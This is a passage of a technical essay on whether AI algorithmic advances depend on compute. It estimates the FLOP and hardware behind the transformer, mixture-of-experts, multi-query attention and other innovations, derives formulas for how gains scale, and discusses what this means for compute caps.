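The compute needed for validation depends on how large the confirming runs must be. Suppose a hundred ideas look good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and researchers must retest each one at 10²² FLOP to find the few that still work. The first round takes 10²¹ FLOP in total and the second takes 10²⁴. A group with eight H100s could finish the first round in under four days but would need about ten years for the second. A company with 100,000 H100s could do the second round in seven hours.

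## What it can mean for an advance to depend on compute

Josephson and Greenblatt were partly answering different questions. When he introduced his essay on LessWrong, Josephson wrote that the improvements that help most at scale "require the most compute to find and validate". But his group's experiments compared finished methods at two scales, which measures how much a method helps after someone has found it. Greenblatt's reply was mostly about finding it. An advance can depend on compute in at least four senses:

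- Discovery is the compute researchers need to notice that an idea is promising.
- Validation is the compute they need to be confident that the idea will work in a large run.
- Benefit is how much the advance helps a training run of a given size, and how that gain changes as runs grow.
- Hardware capacity is the speed and memory of the chips that researchers must have at the same time to run the method at all.

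The Chicago group mixes these senses in its argument about the transformer. Foley and colleagues allowed that someone might have invented the transformer before there was enough compute to train one, but argued that its benefits came only once hardware could hold such models in memory and calculate attention efficiently. This argument is about hardware capacity and is compatible with Greenblatt's claim about discovery. In its revised paper, the group concedes the point about discovery, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about validation.

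The transformer also needed only modest hardware by current standards. The 2017 team used one machine with eight chips. Barnett estimates that the chips' combined peak speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

Hardware capacity deserves its own category because some methods need many chips but very little calculation. For example, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) divides a model among chips during training. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 160 gigabytes. That is twice the memory of an H100, so training is impossible if each chip must keep a full copy. ZeRO splits the copy, so each of 64 chips would hold 2.5 gigabytes. The mathematical result is the same, and a few training steps are enough to show that the method works. Barnett counts the FLOP as negligible, but the tests used hardware equivalent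 to about 50 H100s.

Researchers can sometimes make up for a lack of chips by waiting. An experiment of 10²² FLOP takes about seven hours on a thousand H100s and more than nine months on one. But waiting doesn't help if the experiment is meant to measure how well 50 chips exchange data.

### The gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats a gain as a function of compute, f(C), because the gain can change with scale. A new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f(10²²) is 5, for example, the new method needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the old one at 10²² FLOP.

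Suppose that both methods follow scaling laws with the same floor E:

old loss = E + a·C^(−α)

new loss = E + b·C^(−β)

The exponents α and β determine how fast each loss falls, and a and b determine how high each curve starts. To find f, give the new method C/f and set the two losses equal. The floor cancels, which leaves

b·(C/f)^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

and therefore

(C/f)^β = (b/a)·C^α

Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives C/f = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). Dividing C by this gives the gain:

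f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with compute. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the exponent is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Since 100,000^0.2 is 10, the gain grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold rise in compute.

The exponents don't determine where the new method starts to win. That also depends on a and b, and the break-even point, where f(C) = 1, is

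C = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

Suppose two advances both have the exponents above, but one breaks even at 10¹² FLOP and the other at 10²². In an experiment of 10¹⁷ FLOP, the first cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, and the second multiplies it by ten. Their gains grow at the same rate, but a student could find the first on a single chip, while the second would look harmful in every experiment below 10²² FLOP. Finding the second would take a very large run or a careful extrapolation. So we can't tell how much compute a discovery needs just from evidence that its gain grows with scale.

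Quoting a single number can also mislead, because the gain depends on whether we fix the compute used by the old method or the new one. If the break-even point is 10¹⁷ FLOP, the formula gives a gain of 100x at C = 10²⁷, so the new method can match a 10²⁷ FLOP run of the old one with 10²⁵ FLOP. But a company that uses 10²⁷ FLOP on the new method gets a model that the old method could match only with about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a gain of about 316x. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one is more relevant to a company with a fixed stock of chips, which would probably use its compute to train a better model rather than save it.

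Real methods may not fit this formula. If one method's loss levels off above the other's, no amount of compute will close the gap and the ratio is undefined. Each curve should also show its method at its best. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the same research, argued that some comparisons don't do this for MoE and so underestimate it. With equal FLOP, an MoE model and an ordinary transformer need very different amounts of training text per parameter used.

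The choice of old method matters just as much. On the Origin projects that the gain of MoE transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. For the gain of the same models over ordinary transformers, it uses a constant 2x, taken from the literature. An advance can therefore be compute-dependent relative to one predecessor but not another.

### How the measure changes the label

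The benefit of MQA depends on how it is measured. At best, it leaves training loss unchanged. The memory it saves during text generation grows with the model in gigabytes, but can shrink relative to the model's size. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the keys and values take up about 31% as much memory as the parameters in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, but only about 17% as much in one with 80 layers and 64 heads. The larger model therefore has proportionally less to gain unless it also handles longer texts or serves more users.

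Developers have moved to much longer texts, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, counts MQA among the innovations that made these practical. MQA's benefit probably depends more on text length than on training compute, a difference the Chicago group's label can't capture.

FlashAttention's category depends on whether gains are measured in FLOP or in training time. It saves no FLOP, so the group gave it a gain of 1x and called it compute-independent. In their revised experiments, though, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, speedups of about 1.3x and 1.5x. The speedup was greater for the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

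The chips' peak speed limits gains of this kind. If a training job already runs at 40% of that speed, no method that leaves the arithmetic unchanged can make it more than 2.5 times faster on the same chips. It can also be unclear whether there was a gain at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose training runs at 60% of peak speed, falls to 40% when the company adds more chips, and returns to 60% after engineers improve the software. The engineers achieved a 1.5x gain over the slow version, but efficiency is the same as in the previous year, so all the progress since then seems to come from the extra chips.

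Training loss is least useful for measuring gains from methods that developers apply after pretraining. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. The aim is better performance on tasks, which pretraining loss doesn't directly measure. Forethought thinks RLVR probably helps more at larger scale but knows of no study that cleanly measures how its gain varies with compute. Such a study would be hard to design because RLVR comes after several other stages of training, and much of its value may lie in helping the model handle unfamiliar tasks, an ability that has no agreed measure. Epoch AI cites one experiment in which improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves.

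One reason to expect a threshold is that RLVR needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, 16 tries will include at least one success about 81% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is about 0.0016%, and training has almost nothing to reinforce.

Most of the compute that matters here went into pretraining the starting model. A small group can download a strong model and experiment with RLVR without doing that pretraining itself. Barnett's estimates likewise leave out the compute used in the earlier work an innovation builds on. An idea may therefore take little compute to discover, but only after someone else has completed a very large training run.

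### Seven advances in four senses

In the table below, "small" means experiments that eight H100s could finish within a few days. A question mark means the entry is uncertain.

| Advance | Discovery | Validation | Benefit | Hardware capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Small | Small for translation, larger for general language models? | Clear at small scale, and growing | Low |
| MoE | Small? | Large? | Probably growing | High memory, since the chips must hold every expert |
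| MQA | Small | Moderate, to check for lost quality? | Cheaper generation, especially for long texts | Low |
| RoPE | Small | Small | About constant? | Low |
| FlashAttention | Small | Small, since the output is the same | Saves time but no FLOP | Low, but depends on the chip's memory design |
| ZeRO | Negligible | Negligible FLOP | Mainly for models too large for one chip | High |
| RLVR | Small, given a strong pretrained model? | Large? | Probably growing? | Enough to run a strong model many times? |

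Several entries have question marks because public information is limited. Barnett's catalogue covers only pretraining and doesn't include the original papers on MoE or MQA. It does include DeepSeek's later version of MoE, whose experiments used about 3,000 times as much compute as the transformer's, but much of that may have gone into confirming and refining the design. For RoPE, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a group of changes including RoPE hardly altered the scaling exponent. The researchers expect RoPE's own gain to depend on text length, and they used only short texts.

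No row is high in every column. The transformer took little compute to discover, but its benefit grows with compute. ZeRO needs many chips but almost no FLOP. The Chicago group set aside methods like ZeRO as "compute-unlocking", but the largest models would be hard to train without them.

### Which sense matters for which question

A software-only process mainly depends on discovery and validation, because every experiment uses part of a fixed supply of compute. Benefit determines how much the process gains from a success, measured in the largest training run the existing chips can support. If a company can train with at most 10²⁷ FLOP, an advance that only starts to help above 10²⁸ FLOP is useless to it, even if the advance is easy to find. Such a company already has a large stock of chips, so hardware capacity is rarely the obstacle.

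Hardware capacity matters much more for limits on chips. Barnett distinguishes a cap on total operations, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month, from a cap on the hardware that someone may own, such as five H100s. The original ZeRO tests needed roughly ten times the capacity of five H100s, so the hardware cap would have ruled them out, but the cap on operations would have allowed them if the researchers could borrow enough chips for a short time. Neither cap would have prevented the original transformer experiments.

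How much an advance's benefit depends on compute also matters for limits on the size of training runs. Forethought argues that such a limit would remain more effective if most gains grow with compute, because better algorithms would then help models below the limit less than past estimates of progress suggest.

### A better way to draw the distinction

The Chicago group recommends that researchers guess in advance whether an idea is compute-dependent and, if they think it is, plan a larger test rather than reject the idea after a small one. This is sensible, but it requires some way of guessing. The group noticed that all the advances it classified as compute-dependent change the attention mechanism, and warned that the pattern might be a coincidence. The pattern doesn't hold for MoE. The revised paper describes MoE as splitting attention among experts, but the standard design replaces the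 feed-forward networks and leaves attention alone.

Describing each sense separately would be more informative. A statement about benefit should give the old method, the measure, the amount of compute and how fast the gain changes with compute. An invented example is "5x over an ordinary transformer in pretraining loss at 10²² FLOP, growing by 30% for every tenfold rise in compute". A statement about hardware capacity need only give the smallest number of chips on which the method runs.

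For discovery and validation, the best measure is the compute needed for the smallest set of experiments that would convince a careful researcher, as a share of the compute used in the largest training runs of the time. An advance would count as compute-dependent in one of these senses if the experiments had to be near-frontier, meaning that they used at least 1% of the compute of such a run. A share is better than a fixed number of FLOP because frontier runs grow quickly.

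The word "smallest" matters because researchers can use more compute than an advance needs. The largest run in the original transformer paper took about 2% of the compute of the most expensive rival translation system. The transformer came from near-frontier work for its field if we count the compute the researchers used, but they probably didn't need that much, since later experiments found a gain of about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP. However, the later researchers already knew how to build and tune a good transformer, which the original team had to work out.

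A yes-or-no label loses most of this information. Josephson acknowledged that advances depend on compute to varying degrees and don't fit neatly into his two categories. The label also leaves out gains that shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites research which found that removing low-quality text from training data helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

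The gain from an advance can also fall and then rise as compute grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a better one, known as Chinchilla scaling, which gives more weight to text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule, assuming the 2022 scaling law is correct. The formula gives a gain of about 2.6x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost none at 10¹⁹, 3.4x at 10²² and 18x at 10²⁴. Tests at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ would therefore suggest that the benefit disappears with scale, while tests at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁴ would suggest that it depends strongly on compute.

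Chinchilla scaling is also a better candidate than the transformer for an advance whose discovery depended on compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the 2020 error went uncorrected until 2022 partly because it mattered little before training runs became huge, and partly because exposing it took many large runs. Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments used about 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the compute of GPT-3.5, which is above the 1% line. But later researchers traced the error to the small size of the 2020 models, leaving some parameters uncounted, and a poorly chosen training schedule. More careful small-scale experiments might have caught at least part of it.

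## How much compute the original experiments used

Greenblatt's argument rests on his estimate that the final experiments behind the transformer, MoE and MQA took about 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Google researchers wrote the three original papers between 2017 and 2019, and Noam Shazeer worked on all of them. The papers contain enough detail to check the estimate, which is about right for the transformer and MQA. It is too low for MoE, whose largest runs took several times as much compute, but MoE also had a clear advantage in runs of less than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

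### The transformer

Vaswani and colleagues trained their translation models on one machine with eight P100s, an Nvidia chip from 2016. The base model took 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds, or roughly 12 hours. The big model took 300,000 steps of one second, or 3.5 days. To convert time into compute, they assumed that each chip sustained 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. For the base model this gives

43,200 seconds × 8 chips × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

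and the same calculation gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the big model.

These figures are probably too high. Barnett puts the peak speed of the eight chips at 8.48 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the team assumed that they ran at about 90% of their peak, when 40% is good for a large training job today. We can also count the arithmetic directly. Each step used about 25,000 tokens of the source language and 25,000 of the target language. One part of the network processes the source and another part the target, so each of the base model's 65 million parameters handled about 25,000 tokens per step. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took

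6 × 65 million × 25,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The big model, with 213 million parameters, comes to 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The figures published in "Attention Is All You Need" are still the right ones for comparing the transformer with competing models, because the paper estimated those models' compute in the same way.

On English–German, the two strongest single networks among those rivals were ConvS2S, a convolutional network, and an LSTM with MoE layers. ConvS2S scored 25.16 BLEU using 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM scored 26.03 using 2.0 × 10¹⁹. The base transformer scored 27.3 and the big one 28.4.

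The team also trained 18 variants of the base model to find out which parts mattered. The smallest had half the usual width and 28 million parameters, and needed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. On a development set, it scored 24.5, a variant with two layers instead of six scored 23.7, and the base model scored 25.8. If these gaps were the same on the test set, the two small models would have scored about 26.0 and 25.2, roughly level with the best single-model rivals. They probably used several times less compute than those rivals, even allowing for the different ways of counting it. This evidence is indirect because the team did not train an LSTM of the same size for comparison.

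On English–French, which had eight times as many sentence pairs as English–German, the small base transformer scored below every listed rival. Every rival with a published compute figure had used at least 30 times as much compute, but a researcher who looked only at the scores might have dropped the idea.

The architecture also did well with little data. The team trained a four-layer transformer on only 40,000 examples to identify the grammatical structure of English sentences. It scored 91.3 on the standard measure, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network that also treated the task as a kind of translation, and 91.7 for a recurrent system designed specifically for grammar.

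### Mixture-of-experts

Before the transformer existed, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) placed a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer between two LSTM layers in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Their smallest experiments used a benchmark of about 830 million words of news. The team trained each model for 10 passes through the text, which usually took 12 to 16 hours on 16 older Nvidia chips (K40s). Each MoE model sent every word through four experts. All the models did about the same amount of arithmetic per word, so the main difference between them was the number of parameters.

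| Model | Parameters, without the word tables | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary LSTM of equal cost | 9 million | 44.7 |
| MoE with 4 experts, all active | 8 million | 45.0 |
| MoE with 32 experts | 38 million | 39.7 |
| MoE with 256 experts | 273 million | 35.7 |
| MoE with 4,096 experts | 4.3 billion | 34.1 |

The model with 32 experts already had 11% lower perplexity than the best ordinary LSTM. The researchers measured its speed at 0.87 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, so a 14-hour run took about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than the base transformer. Greenblatt was unsure whether MoE helps at very small scale, but these results show that it did, at least when added to an LSTM.

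The gain was also large. The best published LSTM on this benchmark had reached a perplexity of 34.7 after the same number of passes, using 32 K40s for 59 hours. At the LSTM's measured speed, that run took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model with 4,096 experts did slightly better with 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 11x. The gain in chip-hours was about 8x, because the MoE run used a smaller share of its chips' capacity. The large LSTM came from a 2016 paper by a different team, though Noam Shazeer was on both teams. The MoE team retrained one of the smaller models from that paper and got nearly the same result, so differences in training probably explain little of the gap.

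The Chicago group used much larger models to estimate a 7–11x gain from mixture-of-experts (MoE), which it called compute-dependent. In the original experiments, the gain was already that large below 10¹⁸ FLOP. Those experiments compared MoE with LSTMs, while the Chicago group compared it with ordinary transformers, but a researcher in 2017 had only LSTMs to beat.

Building a good MoE layer took skill because the router tends to send inputs to the same few experts, which then learn faster than the others and receive even more. The team added two penalties to the loss to spread the inputs more evenly. Without them, the busiest of 256 experts received about 18 times the average load, and perplexity rose from 35.6 to 39.8. Even without the penalties, the model beat the ordinary LSTMs by a wide margin.

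The researchers thought scale mattered, mainly the scale of the data. Earlier work on networks that use only some of their parameters for each input had relied on up to 600,000 images, which they considered too few to train millions of parameters, let alone billions. On the news benchmark, their own gains tapered off beyond about a billion parameters. They therefore built a corpus of 100 billion words. After the first 10 billion words, a model with 65,536 experts had 30% lower perplexity than an LSTM that used the same amount of compute, and after all 100 billion it had 39% lower perplexity. The small experiments could show that MoE worked, but not how many experts were worth using.

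The largest models also needed a lot of memory. One with 137 billion parameters ran on 128 K40s, which together have about as much memory as 19 H100s. It performed slightly worse than the version half its size.

The translation runs used the most compute. An English–French MoE model trained for six days on 64 K40s and scored 40.56 BLEU. Google's existing LSTM system had trained for six days on 96 K80s and scored 39.92. Vaswani and colleagues later estimated that the English–French MoE run used 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but they assumed 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, and the MoE language models had reached only 0.74 to 1.56 × 10¹². At those speeds, the run took between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single model for twelve language pairs trained for twelve days, also on 64 chips, and beat the existing multilingual system on 11 of the 12 pairs.

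Greenblatt's figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP is therefore 2 to 25 times too low for the final MoE experiments, depending on the run and the counting method. But the 32-expert model, which used about a fourteenth of that compute, fits his guess that researchers first noticed each advance in much smaller runs.

### Multi-query attention

Shazeer trained his translation models on 32 cores of TPUv3, a chip that Google designed for its own use, in about two hours each. He gave no FLOP figures, but each step used 32,768 tokens of each language, so a run took

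6 × 211 million × 32,768 × 100,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The paper's six language models each took about three hours and 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Together with its eight translation models, they used roughly 10²⁰ FLOP.

Most of this compute went into checking that sharing keys and values did not make the model much worse. On the translation test set, MQA scored 28.5 BLEU and standard attention 28.4 when the models searched over several candidate translations. When they chose the most likely token each time, MQA scored 27.5 and standard attention 27.7. The main comparison was with more obvious ways to save memory, such as using fewer heads or shorter keys and values. Those versions scored between 25.8 and 26.2 on the development set, against 26.5 for MQA and 26.7 for standard attention.

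Measuring the speedup took far less compute. Shazeer had the models translate 1,024 sequences at once, generating 128 tokens for each, on eight cores of an older TPU. Each generation step took 47 milliseconds with standard attention and 3.9 with MQA. The whole test would have taken about six seconds with standard attention and half a second with MQA, and it needed less than 10¹⁴ FLOP. Speed doesn't depend on what a model has learned, so an untrained model would have shown the same improvement. The speedup was smaller, about sixfold, when the models searched over four candidate translations.

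### How long the runs would take today

The table uses direct counts of arithmetic operations where possible. For the MoE translation models, it uses the range of speeds the team measured on its language models. The last column again assumes 40% of an H100's peak speed.

| Run | Original hardware | Original time | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE language model, 32 experts | 16 K40s | 12–16 hours | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 30 minutes |
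| MoE, English–French | 64 K40s | 6 days | 2–5 × 10¹⁹ | 17–35 hours |
| MoE, twelve language pairs | 64 K40s | 12 days | 0.5–1 × 10²⁰ | 1.5–3 days |
| Base transformer | 8 P100s | 12 hours | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 40 minutes |
| Big transformer | 8 P100s | 3.5 days | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7 hours |
| MQA translation model | 32 TPUv3 cores | 2 hours | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 hours |
| MQA language model | 32 TPUv3 cores | 3 hours | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7 hours |

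An H100 needs 2.8 hours to perform 10¹⁹ FLOP at the usual precision, even at peak speed, so Greenblatt's estimate of "about an hour" is too low. An hour is about right for the base transformer and the small MoE model.

Most of these runs would take longer than the table suggests. Small networks multiply matrices that are too small to use an H100's full speed, and LSTMs use even less of it. The peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s applies only to 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Vaswani and colleagues based their estimate on 32-bit arithmetic. Even if every run took five times as long, the big transformer would need only about a day and a half on one chip.

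### Failed trials and prototypes

The published runs were only part of the experiments. In a footnote, Vaswani and colleagues credit Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", but their paper shows only about twenty. Barnett's total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP covers only the published models. By the six-FLOP rule, the 20 English–German models in the paper's comparison of variants took about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP altogether and the two English–French models about 1.1 × 10¹⁹, which add up to his total.

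Nobody has published a log of the failures, but some of the researchers later described the prototypes in interviews. Around 2014, Jakob Uszkoreit began thinking about replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another. He persuaded a few colleagues at Google to try it on short pieces of text. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes the result, a small network without recurrence that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

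Parikh and colleagues' basic model had 382,000 parameters, not counting the word representations, and ignored word order. It got 86.3% of the test pairs right, the same as the best LSTM-based model, which had about nine times as many parameters. Adding attention within each sentence raised accuracy to 86.8%. They trained on a single machine for 50 million steps of four sentence pairs each. If a pair has about 20 words, the whole run took less than 10¹⁶ FLOP, under a hundredth of the base transformer's compute. The task was much easier than translation, but the result suggested that attention could work without recurrence.

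Most of Uszkoreit's collaborators moved on to using the method in Google's products. He found new collaborators, including Illia Polosukhin and Ashish Vaswani, and they built a translation model. By Uszkoreit's account, it soon matched the best alternatives to LSTMs but was no better than LSTMs, and progress stalled. Then Noam Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project in a corridor, joined the team and wrote his own version of the code, which worked much better. Aidan Gomez, an intern on the team, remembered the following weeks as rapid trial and error, as they removed and replaced one component after another. Some odd results came from simple mistakes, such as forgetting to block the model from seeing later words.

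The scores kept rising after that. In an early abstract, still on the conference's website, Vaswani and colleagues reported 27.5 BLEU on English–German with a 165-million-parameter model. The big model in the finished paper scores 28.4.

These accounts suggest that the team was short of skill and time more than compute. A thousand trials the size of the base model, about fifty for every model the team published, would take 10²¹ FLOP, or one H100 running for a month. One machine with eight P100s would have needed about 15 months, so the team would have had to use several, but Google had plenty.

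The stalled prototype also supports the other side. For a while, a small experiment with a mediocre implementation showed no advantage over LSTMs, and an automated search that dropped every idea that showed no advantage at that stage would have missed the transformer. Larger runs might have revealed the advantage despite the flaws, as Forethought's argument about scale and skill implies. But better code solved the problem, and the decisive comparison still ran on one machine.

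### Earlier ideas

The transformer paper also built on work by other groups. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). The standard network of the time compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. With attention, the network could use information from every position in the source as it produced each word.

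Bahdanau and colleagues trained each of their main models for about five days. A single 2014 GPU running at its full speed of about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s would perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time. On English–French translation, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a gain large enough to notice without a scaling law. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, a model with attention beat one without it that was trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

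MoE is much older. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) divided a vowel-recognition task among several very simple networks. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1990) tested the same design and found that it generalized better than a single network on many variations of the task. Experiments of this kind could now run on any laptop.

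The early designs did not save compute, because the standard router gave some weight to every expert, so every expert had to run. In 2013 another group used mixtures of experts as layers within a deeper network and suggested that running only some of the experts could save compute. The 2017 team turned this into a method that worked with thousands of experts.

Researchers found the basic idea of MoE with almost no compute, but about 26 years passed before it gave large gains in language models. This supports the Chicago group's claim that some benefits arrive only with scale. It also shows how hard validation can be, since a researcher in 1991 could not have told from vowel recognition that this idea, among many others that did well on small tasks, would one day reduce compute needs tenfold.

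### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled his catalogue of 36 innovations from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some figures came from correspondence with the papers' authors.

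| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | Chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Builds tokens from common letter sequences | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | – | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Combines three ways of splitting a training run among chips | Negligible | 479 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Saves time moving data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Shares keys and values within groups of heads | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.2 |
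| Context parallelism | 2023 | Splits long texts among chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses keys and values | 1.56 × 10²³ | Unknown |

The compute used in the original experiments varied widely. The experiments for multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, used about 3,900 times as much compute as those for the transformer. One H100 would need about 12 years to run the multi-head latent attention experiments.

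Of the nine innovations that needed negligible FLOP, five used hardware equivalent to more than eight H100s. PTD-P needed the equivalent of 479 H100s because it was designed to make a very large cluster work efficiently.

About half of the innovations fit under a cap at GPT-2's training compute or at eight H100s, so Barnett concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he thought US export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for it.

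The compute used in the experiments rose sharply over time, which the averages don't show. With the estimate of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 23 of the 36 innovations fall under the first cap. Only one of the eight from 2024 does, a method for spreading work among experts without an extra penalty in the loss. The other seven each used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed most of the 2017 experiments but hardly any of the more recent ones, at least as researchers ran them.

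The figure for the hardware cap is also less certain than it looks. Barnett found the hardware for only 23 innovations, and 14 of those needed eight H100s or less. Most of the innovations without a hardware figure used a lot of compute, including ten of the twelve that used at least 10²² FLOP. On eight H100s, 10²² FLOP takes more than a month and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP takes about a year and a half, so these ten would have been impractical. If the cap had ruled them all out, the share of innovations within it would be between 39% and 47%.

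There are other reasons for caution. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek produced 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. Companies may also prefer not to disclose their hardware.

### Does rising use mean rising need?

Barnett found that the FLOP used for experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain all of this growth, and researchers were spending more.

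Researchers may have used more compute simply because it was available. Those with more hardware used more FLOP, and five of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek, which was building large models anyway. In two of those five cases, DeepSeek adopted a method that others had already published, so it used the compute to validate or adapt an idea rather than discover it.

The experiments had not grown relative to the largest models of the time. Those for multi-head latent attention used about 0.7% as much compute as GPT-4, while the big transformer had used 2% as much as the rival model that used the most compute. Of the eight innovations from 2024, only multi-token prediction used more than 1% of GPT-4's compute. The experiments for the other seven were not near-frontier by the 1% standard, though most universities could not have afforded them.

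Reducing the memory that attention uses is a useful test case because researchers worked on the same problem three times. The experiments took about 10²⁰ FLOP for multi-query attention (MQA) in 2019, 1.9 × 10²¹ for grouped-query attention in 2023 and 1.56 × 10²³ for multi-head latent attention in 2024. The memory savings can be calculated by simple multiplication in every case, so the extra compute was not needed to measure them. Quality may have become harder to measure, because MQA had already come close to standard attention and a successor had to come closer still. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs if the random variation stays the same.

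This could increase the compute needed to find recent innovations, even if their gains do not depend on scale. As researchers use up the large improvements, the remaining ones become harder to distinguish from noise, so testing them takes more runs. But each extra run can be small, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could do the runs in parallel, with none near frontier scale.

Researchers can also test a change on a large model without training one from scratch. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) took models with standard attention, merged their keys and values, and trained them further with 5% of the original compute. The resulting grouped-query models came close to standard attention in quality and to MQA in speed. If most of the 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in Barnett's estimate went into this extra training, the original models took around 4 × 10²² FLOP, which his total leaves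 out. If a large model already exists, this method cuts the compute needed for validation by a factor of about 20. But it works only for changes that can be made to a finished network, so it could not have been used to turn an LSTM into a transformer.

Barnett adds that scarce compute might push researchers toward innovations that need less of it. A more direct way to measure how much compute was needed would be to repeat the 2024 experiments with 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP and see whether the same methods still outperform the alternatives.

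## Whether the gains grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues reran the oldest of these comparisons with very small models. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same kind of text and measured how the gap between them changed as compute grew. Their results are the most direct evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They also found that the advantage was already large in runs that an H100 could finish in a few seconds.

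The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, accounts for efficiency gains of 6,930x between 2012 and 2023. The latest version of the paper accounts for 3,360x over the same period.

### Small improvements combine poorly

The team began with ablations, replacing one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters to see how much each contributed. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is still poor. Its perplexity is about 200, meaning its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

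| Newer component | Older component | Purpose | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block | RMSNorm after each block | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87x |
| AdamW | SGD | Determines how training adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| RoPE | Sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Shapes the output of the feed-forward network | 1.17x |
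| Cosine schedule | Other schedules | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | Under 1.05x |

The team also built a transformer with 2017 versions of everything in the table except the optimizer. If the separate gains multiplied, this model would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern transformer, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

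The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The measured figures of 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted to many training runs, while single runs give 2.7x and 5.9x. Either way, the gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may do worse in a modern model than in the model it came from. Multiplying the gains on a list like the Chicago group's therefore tends to overstate the total.

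### The transformer's lead over the LSTM

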